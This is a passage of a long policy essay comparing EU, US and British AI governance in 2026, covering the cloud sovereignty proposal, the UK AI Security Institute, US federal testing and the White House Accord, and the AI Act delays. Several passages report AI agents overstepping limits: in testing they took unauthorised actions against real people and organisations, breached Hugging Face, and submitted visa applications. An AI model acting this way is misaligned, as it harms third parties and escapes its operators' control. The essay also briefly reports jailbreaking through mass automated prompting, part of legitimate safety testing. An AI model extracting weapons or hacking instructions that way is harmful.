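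Other passages in the proposal are industrial policy. Public buyers would have to use criteria that reward "EU added value" when choosing cloud services and AI systems, and the Commission says it wants "concrete opportunities for smaller EU-based providers". CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* describes the change as a shift from judging how services operate to judging who controls them. CCIA Europe's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), a statement from a technology industry lobby, calls the proposal protectionist for excluding trusted providers because of where they are headquartered. That charge is much stronger against this proposal than against the AI Act, even if the security worry is sincere, because a government can fear a foreign kill switch and also want to help local companies.

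CADA was still a proposal when it drew these reactions. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) confirms that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in the decision, so either could weaken or block the ownership rules.

### Greenland and the loss of trust

In early 2026 the Trump administration repeatedly but unsuccessfully demanded that the United States acquire or control Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO ally. Although the dispute had nothing to do with technology, *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) calls it a turning point for European officials, many of whom became more determined to rely less on the United States.

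Scott bases this partly on two Atlantic Council workshops, which he also wrote up in the DFRLab paper. The first, in May 2026, covered police access to data, and the second, in June, covered digital sovereignty. One participant in June described a "material shift" in how European capitals saw Washington. Participants thought Greenland had mattered more than a decade of quarrels over digital regulation. A government that pressures an ally over territory might also use the ally's dependence on its cloud companies against it. A supplier can also withhold a product, as Europeans noticed in 2026 when the EU lacked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

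Participants disagreed about how likely a cut-off was. Some noted that individual countries had lost access to SWIFT, the messaging network for international bank payments, without the global financial system collapsing, and they doubted that cloud services were more fragile. The SWIFT precedent does not show, however, that a country losing access would itself be safe. Others answered that the conflict over police data already showed dependence being turned into legal leverage. Talks on an EU–US agreement to settle that conflict were well advanced before Trump returned to office but had stalled by the time of the workshops.

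Scott selected the fourteen to eighteen participants in each workshop, who spoke anonymously. Microsoft, which sells cloud services to European governments, funded the paper, and its representatives took part. The paper's recommendation to reserve ownership rules for a few clearly justified cases would suit Microsoft, although DFRLab says that most participants favoured it and that no single organisation shaped the conclusions. Von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address* also supports the finding about Greenland. She listed standing up for Greenland among Europe's achievements and said that "only Europe can provide true sovereignty to Europeans".

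Work on the sovereignty package began before the dispute over Greenland, however. The Commission began consulting on CADA in October 2024, and in December 2025 the Council asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services. By mid-January 2026, *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026) had concluded that American hostility during 2025 was speeding up Europe's search for alternatives. Some Europeans want independence as protection against coercion, and others want it to build stronger companies. The workshop participants said that a third purpose had come to dominate since early 2026, which was to send a political signal of lost trust. They criticised the package for trying to serve all three purposes at once.

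### Disagreement inside the EU

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report for the Commission in 2024 on why Europe was falling behind economically. The report treated regulation as a serious obstacle to European AI, and in September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. His position only partly matches Washington's, since the Commission also cites his report as a reason to cut dependence on foreign cloud providers. Von der Leyen has taken up his advice on both regulation and foreign dependence. She said in September 2026 that twelve simplification packages, covering many fields besides technology, were saving about €17 billion a year in administrative costs.

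It is unclear how much of Europe's lag in AI comes from its rules. GMF found that fragmented capital markets, energy costs, the loss of talent, and limited access to computing power and data were more immediate barriers. It also pointed out that the AI Act can hardly explain much of the gap, because many of its provisions had not yet taken effect. But companies may also hold back because of rules they expect.

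Others in Europe fear that the Commission is giving up its rules. In January 2025, French politicians were already pressing it to stand firm on online platforms. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a member of the European Parliament, urged Brussels "not to tremble", and Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that it should enforce its laws firmly or hand the powers back to member states, according to ANSA's *Belligerent Big Tech puts EU on defensive in new Trump era* (2025). The Commission's later plans to loosen parts of the AI Act made such critics angrier.

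In her speech of 16 September 2026, von der Leyen called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" and planned to invite the leading American laboratories to discuss slowing the most advanced AI development (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*). Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, replied that her Commission had teamed up with the industry to deregulate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, welcomed her directness about those risks but said that clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems were still missing.

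In the same speech she said that Europe did not need to develop the most advanced AI to gain the most from it. This is hard to reconcile with CADA, which describes such AI as a critical strategic asset and would give European projects computing time to build it. If Europe mostly uses American models, its right to regulate them matters more, and its independence will remain limited.

Member states disagree about how much independence they want. France has moved furthest towards European suppliers, and workshop participants saw it as pressing for foreign legal control to count heavily in CADA's risk assessments. Poland and other eastern members are more reluctant to loosen their ties to the United States, Scott writes, often because they depend on it for their security. Since each government would carry out its own assessments, Poland could reserve the top two levels for far fewer services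 than France.

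## The British case for government testing and international agreement

Britain asks less of AI developers than California does, since California makes the largest ones publish their safety plans. Yet Britain spends more on testing their models than the US federal government does, and it wants international agreements of a kind that Trump rejects. Commentators often place Britain halfway between the United States and the European Union on AI, but a midpoint would be a lighter version of the EU's AI Act, and Britain has no such law. British politicians have encouraged the description. In the *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026), given in June, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, refused either to ignore AI or to "remove the guardrails completely", and offered "a third path".

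British ministers have relied on a technical institute instead of a general AI law, on close ties with American developers, and more recently on principles that governments would agree on. Three prime ministers have now taken some version of this approach.

### Sunak, Starmer and Burnham

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded the institute. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told the newspaper. But in October 2023 he argued that a government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand, so testing was to come first. In early 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually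 need legislation, once it understood the risks better.

Starmer's Labour government kept the institute and moved closer to Washington. Three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute and announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic. Critics saw the new name, and the decision not to focus on bias or free speech, as a concession to Trump, who had just issued his order against "ideological bias" in AI. The timing supports the critics, but the institute had worked on security risks since its first months, so its work changed less than the new name suggested. Later that year, in a passage about AI competition in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*, Kyle (2025) said that Britain "must think like the US, not act like the USSR".

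The high point of this policy was the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Starmer and Trump signed on 18 September 2025 during Trump's state visit. It covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, and it provided for AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to work together on testing methods. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain the same week, most of it from Microsoft. But the deal was a memorandum rather than a treaty, and its text made it dependent on progress in wider trade talks. Washington suspended it in December 2025 because American officials wanted more British concessions on matters such as food standards and the tax on digital services. The British government said negotiations would continue in January. Neither complaint concerned AI safety, so Britain's light regulation of AI had not been enough to protect the deal.

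Shortly before Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. But Burnham soon gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet meetings, and by 22 September he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). A day later, he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States while calling for global rules that Trump opposes, according to *Rise to this moment* (Stan, 2026). British ministers consider the partnership compatible with their support for global rules.

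### What expertise buys

AISI has about 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It has £360 million in government funding, which The New York Times contrasts with the roughly $10 million that CAISI was due to receive in 2026. The British figure appears to cover several years, but the gap is large even so. Most AISI staff can earn up to £145,000, and many gave up far higher pay at AI companies to join.

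With that money AISI has built teams that attack models much as a criminal would. When a chatbot refused to list the ingredients for anthrax, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a full recipe. They took about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new OpenAI model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems and found weaknesses in the safeguards of every one.

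The best evidence that expertise helps a government get access to AI models is AISI's testing of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The EU had no access, despite having a much larger market and a general AI law. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Marta Granados Hernández writes that AISI's early recruitment from DeepMind and other laboratories helped it build trust with the companies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all agreed to share models with AISI before release.

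This comparison makes Britain look somewhat better than it should. The AI Office did not yet have its formal powers, and most of the AI Act's duties would not have applied anyway, because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the EU market. So the episode did not test whether legal powers would have worked. Expertise may not fully explain Britain's access either. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told Granados Hernández that its partnership with the US government was built on the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of five English-speaking countries. Brussels could not gain that connection by hiring more experts. Granados Hernández held a Google-sponsored fellowship when she wrote the article, and Google is one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

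A second advantage is that companies have little to fear from AISI. A developer that shows AISI a dangerous flaw gets free help fixing it, whereas showing the same flaw to the AI Office may provide evidence for a fine. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA. In AISI's own tests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the safeguards of one model as for another released six months earlier. Some of that improvement may be due to AISI, but developers also had their own reasons to strengthen their models.

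The institute's expertise is also limited. The New York Times reports that its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. In the summer of 2026, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial intelligence update*, AISI was among the organisations whose AI agents took significant actions during tests that their operators had not intended. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results. Narayan said that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. That is reassuring about the danger, but it also raises doubts about AISI's competence, on which its authority depends.

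### Goodwill can run out

No British regulator can make up for AISI's lack of legal powers. Regulators cannot test a model before release or stop a company from releasing it, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

Doubts about this arrangement arose soon after the institute was founded. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee raised concerns about reports that some developers had not given AISI the early access they had promised at Bletchley Park, according to Computer Weekly. The committee asked the next government to name any company that did not submit its models, Wired-Gov reported.

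Naming a company would not have helped in September 2026, when the White House asked laboratories to delay AISI's access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, but they argue that the institute can no longer take it for granted. A British law might not have settled the matter either, because companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. But companies would at least have had to weigh a British legal duty against the White House's request, and no such duty existed.

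Close ties also raise the question of who influences whom. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute, which removed one obvious conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She also asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

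### The bill that keeps receding

Labour promised binding AI rules in its 2024 manifesto and made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation. No such bill had followed by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers a power to make AI safety regulations, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

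The bill's planned scope also seems to have narrowed during the delay. According to UK Parliament, a witness at a hearing on 29 October 2025 said that the consultation on the bill had reportedly slipped into the new year. The witness expected the bill to cover only what the government called "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would leave out systems such as ChatGPT. The Guardian had reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. If so, American policy influenced British law, the reverse of what American critics usually complain about.

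Pressure for a bill comes from several parties. In June 2026 Lord Holmes, a Conservative who has proposed his own AI bill, asked the government for its assessment of the case for a law covering all sectors, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee called the existing law "patchy and confused" and objected that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their models. It called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses, heavier duties for riskier systems, and advance approval for some high-risk systems. This resembles the AI Act in outline, but prior approval would go further than the Act does for general-purpose models.

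On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Ministers cannot require access to a model, make a company report an incident, or halt a release when AISI and the developer disagree about its safety. The committee criticised the lack of legislation, but it praised AISI's work and wanted to give the institute more resources.

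The government answered the human rights committee on 20 November, six days after its two-month deadline, and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later Burnham told senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He gave no timetable for a bill.

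There is a reasonable argument for that order. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and a company would lose less by delaying or skipping a launch in Britain than in the whole EU. But Sunak's original reason for waiting, that the government did not yet understand the technology, has weakened as AISI has tested more models.

### The Online Safety Act

Britain has shown restraint in regulating AI but still draws American criticism over technology, mostly over the Online Safety Act of 2023. The act requires social networks and other online services, including foreign ones with many British users, to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material. The regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told Starmer in the Oval Office that British limits on speech affected American technology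 companies and, through them, American citizens. The message board 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court that August, arguing that the regulator was trying to censor speech protected by the First Amendment.

Like the DSA in Europe, the Act mainly covers platforms and their content, and AISI has no part in enforcing it. But platform regulation and AI regulation are getting harder to separate. In January 2026 Ofcom and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X over the sexual images made with Grok. An American company can therefore trust AISI with an unreleased model and still think Britain might fine it.

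### The Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his plan for an international agreement on 30 November 2026. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and the group's major economies include the United States, China and the EU. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and he offered AISI's help to other countries. Britain already coordinates the Network of government testing institutes.

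The immediate cause was a letter from AISI. Burnham read parts of it to the MPs, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

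The principles are too general for a company to act on. They set no threshold for a dangerous model, and they do not specify who would choose the independent experts or what would happen if a developer failed a check. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham told the MPs that the experts might work inside the laboratories, which would go well beyond the present arrangements. British law does not yet require independent checks or general reporting of AI incidents, so he is asking other governments to endorse duties that his own has not imposed.

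The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations do not bind its members. Trump could block the Compact or insist on a weaker text, and without the United States it would not include the country where most of the leading developers are based. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) was already describing the two governments as "quite obviously divided" over regulation. Burnham seems to have chosen his words with Trump in mind. He credited the word "guardrails" to Trump and said that "elected governments" must shape AI's future, which partly answers Trump's complaint about unelected globalists. He also said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and was acting as a convener.

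The other difficulty is that AI may advance considerably before the G20 summit in November 2027, where Burnham hopes for agreement. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace, the tasks would be about five times as long by the summit as they were when he spoke. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before then.

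## How far apart the rules stood after the changes of 2026

In 2026 the EU and the United States both did things that do not fit the common description of a deregulating America and a regulating Europe. In July the EU postponed the largest group of duties in the AI Act, less than a week before they were due to start. The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's reporting rules on its first day, spent much of the year arranging to see advanced models before the public does.

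The summary still holds for legislation, but it is a poor guide to how closely officials examine the most advanced models.

### Federal testing by agreement

Federal testing of AI models began under Biden. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration kept both and renegotiated them to fit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

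The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release and continue studying them afterwards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators learn little about whether a model could help with a cyberattack if it refuses to try. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. AISI does much the same technical work in Britain. No federal law requires developers to agree to CAISI's evaluations.

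Trump then gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that he signed an executive order on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Sean Cooksey, Vance's former counsel, called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" in the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and found the rest of the order substantially unchanged.

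The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and which models qualify. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The partners also get access before the public, so officials could see a model well over a month before its public release. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

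CAISI was already testing models before deployment, although *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The bigger change was that an intelligence agency would now decide which models mattered, while the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, had only a consulting role.

### An unpublished rulebook

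On 4 August the White House presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. It appears to leave out models with openly available weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), which would exclude the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. The White House had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

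Some of the sharpest criticism came from opponents of regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had welcomed Vance's Paris speech, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge, where legislators could question it.

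*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, raises a more technical objection. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and judges whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, with government agencies keeping the final decision. This would take time, but it would answer part of the complaint without making the tests public. The government has good reason to keep the tests secret if they describe how to attack computer systems. Secrecy about which companies can become trusted partners is harder to justify, and it contrasts with the AI Act, which any start-up can read.

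### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
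2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The third layer goes further than the text of the AI Act, which lets developers carry out their own evaluations. The EU's Code of Practice, however, often calls for outside evaluators as well. The Accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted, though, that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

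The White House first published deadlines for the Accord on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without having been audited.

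Trump's AI task force has begun to sound more like a regulator. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, it told companies to report such behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The task force's leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They plan a reporting system and have until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Their first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and it is unclear what they could do to a company that did not report such behaviour.

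### What Europe postponed

The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament voted on them on 16 June 2026, in the resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the law took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. If lawmakers had not finished by 2 August, the original deadline would have applied until they did.

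| Part of the AI Act | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, exams and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |
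| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The sixteen-month delay in the first row matters most, because those duties cover many of the decisions in which AI can directly harm an individual. Lawmakers kept the duties and added the ban on sexual images, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts as two separate prohibitions. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers and clarified what it supervises. With some exceptions, the Office now oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

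The Office quickly used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Virkkunen said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, puts the number of providers at more than thirty. It adds that the copyright questions went particularly to companies that had stayed out of informal talks or had not published summaries of their training material. Providers that give misleading answers risk a fine.

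These requests came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euractiv reports that in one case OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Act "is fully enforced". This was a fair description of the rules for general-purpose models, although those on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lawmakers had postponed the duties for high-risk systems six weeks earlier.

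### One model in three markets

Suppose a large American laboratory releases a new model in the EU, the United States and Britain in December 2026. The laboratory used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, has signed the Accord and the Code of Practice, and has testing agreements with CAISI and AISI.

| | EU | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Document** | Law: technical documents for the authorities, information for firms building on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training material | State law: California requires a published safety plan and a report on the new model. Promise: a timetable for safety controls under the Accord | Promise: a published safety plan, as companies agreed at the Seoul summit |
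| **Submit to testing** | Law: the developer tests the model, and the AI Office can demand access to evaluate it | Promise: testing by CAISI, up to 30 days' government access if the NSA counts the model as covered, and an outside audit of controls | Promise: testing by AISI |
| **Report** | Law: serious incidents go to the AI Office. The Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | State law: California must hear of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Federal government: a demand to report rogue behaviour, without a new law behind it | No general duty to report AI incidents |

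European law is clearly stricter, but European officials may not know a model best on the day of its release. The AI Act requires the developer to test the model but does not require officials to examine it first. CAISI and AISI are more likely to have examined it before release, although they have no power to require this. They can also test in depth. Nolan reports that AISI switched off key cyber safeguards in Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for tests in July 2026, which it stopped after its agents acted in unintended ways. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

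The legal difference matters once the laboratory stops cooperating. In Europe it could face a large fine and eventually lose the right to sell the model. In Britain it would face bad publicity. The American case is harder to predict. Neither the June order nor the Accord contains a penalty, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Washington intervened twice in about five weeks in early summer to limit or delay access to frontier models, once through export restrictions. A company that knows this may feel some pressure to accept a voluntary review.

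The gap is wider for a laboratory that openly releases its model's weights, because the AI Act's systemic-risk duties would still apply, while the American preview apparently would not.

### Why Europe delayed

Late technical standards best explain which rules the EU postponed. The AI Act states the duties for high-risk systems in general terms, for example that a system must be suitably accurate and allow human oversight. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these duties into specifications that companies can check their products against. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025, but they were still unfinished when it proposed the delay that November. Without them, a maker of hiring software would have had to guess what counted as accurate enough.

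The Commission's first draft supports this account. It would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. If the standards had been a pretext, the Commission would have had little reason to propose a mechanism that could start the duties sooner.

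But the standards were already late in July 2025, when Regnier publicly ruled out any pause, so something else must have changed the Commission's mind over the next four months. European companies had been pressing hard for a delay. The group that included Mistral, Airbus and ASML wanted two years for both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models. It got sixteen months for most of the high-risk duties and nothing for the general-purpose ones. Europe has many large manufacturers of medical devices and industrial equipment but few developers of frontier models, so the relief went largely where European firms had the most to gain.

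Draghi's advice matches the outcome even more closely, because he had called for a pause in the high-risk rules. His report also predates Trump's re-election, which shows that the economic case against parts of the Act did not originate in Washington. His influence is hard to separate from the companies' influence, because he and the companies made similar arguments and von der Leyen had asked for his report herself. He probably made it easier for her to give way to the companies.

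The United States also put pressure on the EU. Trump had threatened tariffs over European digital rules, and in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that EU officials had been discussing adjustments to the AI Act with his administration. But American officials mostly object to burdens on American AI developers, and the general-purpose rules impose those burdens. Those rules came into force on schedule, with a stronger AI Office to enforce them, which suggests that Washington did not dictate the changes. American companies that sell hiring or credit software do benefit from the delay, and American pressure may also have helped convince commissioners that this was a bad moment for new burdens. The pressure might have more effect on how firmly the AI Office uses its powers, but outsiders will find that hard to judge until the first serious case.

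### National security and everyday harm

The three governments ask similar national security questions about AI models, such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. They differ mainly in which officials get the answers. In the United States, the NSA leads this work, much of which is classified. Britain's AISI is a civilian body with close ties to the intelligence agencies. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Office has no intelligence service of its own to consult. American agencies could learn of a dangerous ability weeks before anyone in Brussels, and the June order does not require them to share what they find.

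The governments disagree about whether AI rules should aim to prevent discrimination. The EU treats unfair hiring or lending software as a reason for new AI rules, though it has postponed most of them. The delay also covers the assessments that public bodies and some companies must make of how a system affects people's rights, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website. The US federal government is working against such rules. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others, as biased software often does. By June 2026 the Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, according to a briefing by the law firm Pillsbury. Britain relies on its general equality law.

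The EU and the United States differ less on consumer protection. The AI Act's transparency rules are meant to prevent deception, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, whether or not AI is involved.

A job applicant whom software unfairly rejects in December 2026 has to rely on older laws, whether in the EU, Britain or the United States. The EU and Britain have data protection rules that restrict fully automated decisions, though Britain loosened its rules in 2025. American applicants can sue under civil rights statutes, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age discrimination case against the software company Workday to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. From December 2027, companies that sell such software in the EU will also have to check their training data for bias and make sure that the system keeps logs.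 Any similar protection for American applicants will depend on their state and on how far the federal government succeeds in overriding state law.

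## Whether European rules are protectionism

Protectionism means shielding a country's own producers from foreign competition. A tariff on imported steel does this openly. Safety laws, taxes and technical standards can do it too, but their authors seldom admit such a purpose, so critics need to show more than that foreign companies bear the cost. It helps to separate three situations:

- **Open discrimination.** The rule names foreigners and treats them worse than local companies.
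- **Disguised discrimination.** The rule is neutral on paper, but its authors designed it to fall on foreigners. Chile once taxed spirits by strength, at rates that rose steeply between 35% and 39% alcohol. Most Chilean spirits were below that range and nearly all imports were above it. The EU complained, and in 1999 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization ruled against Chile.
- **Unequal impact.** The rule is neutral and nobody aimed it at foreigners, but it costs them the most because they lead the market.

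Protectionism usually means open or disguised discrimination, not unequal impact alone. Unequal impact can still be unfair, and trade lawyers argue about when it amounts to discrimination. But a region whose own companies are small can hardly regulate a large industry without affecting foreign companies more. One practical check is whether a European company as big as its American rivals would face the same rule.

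### Testing the AI Act

The AI Act requires foreign companies, but not European ones, to appoint a representative in the EU. This applies to British and Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, and the United States likewise requires foreign manufacturers of medicines and medical devices to name an American agent. Appointing a representative costs a trivial amount compared with training a large model. The requirement is much less restrictive than the ownership rules in the Commission's cloud proposal, CADA.

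Disguised discrimination is harder to rule out. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, and the Commission said at the time that it captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Every model Mistral had released was well below it. A month earlier, when Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were Europe's main hopes in the field, France, Germany and Italy had argued against binding rules for such models. A suspicious American could conclude that the negotiators had set the threshold to spare European companies.

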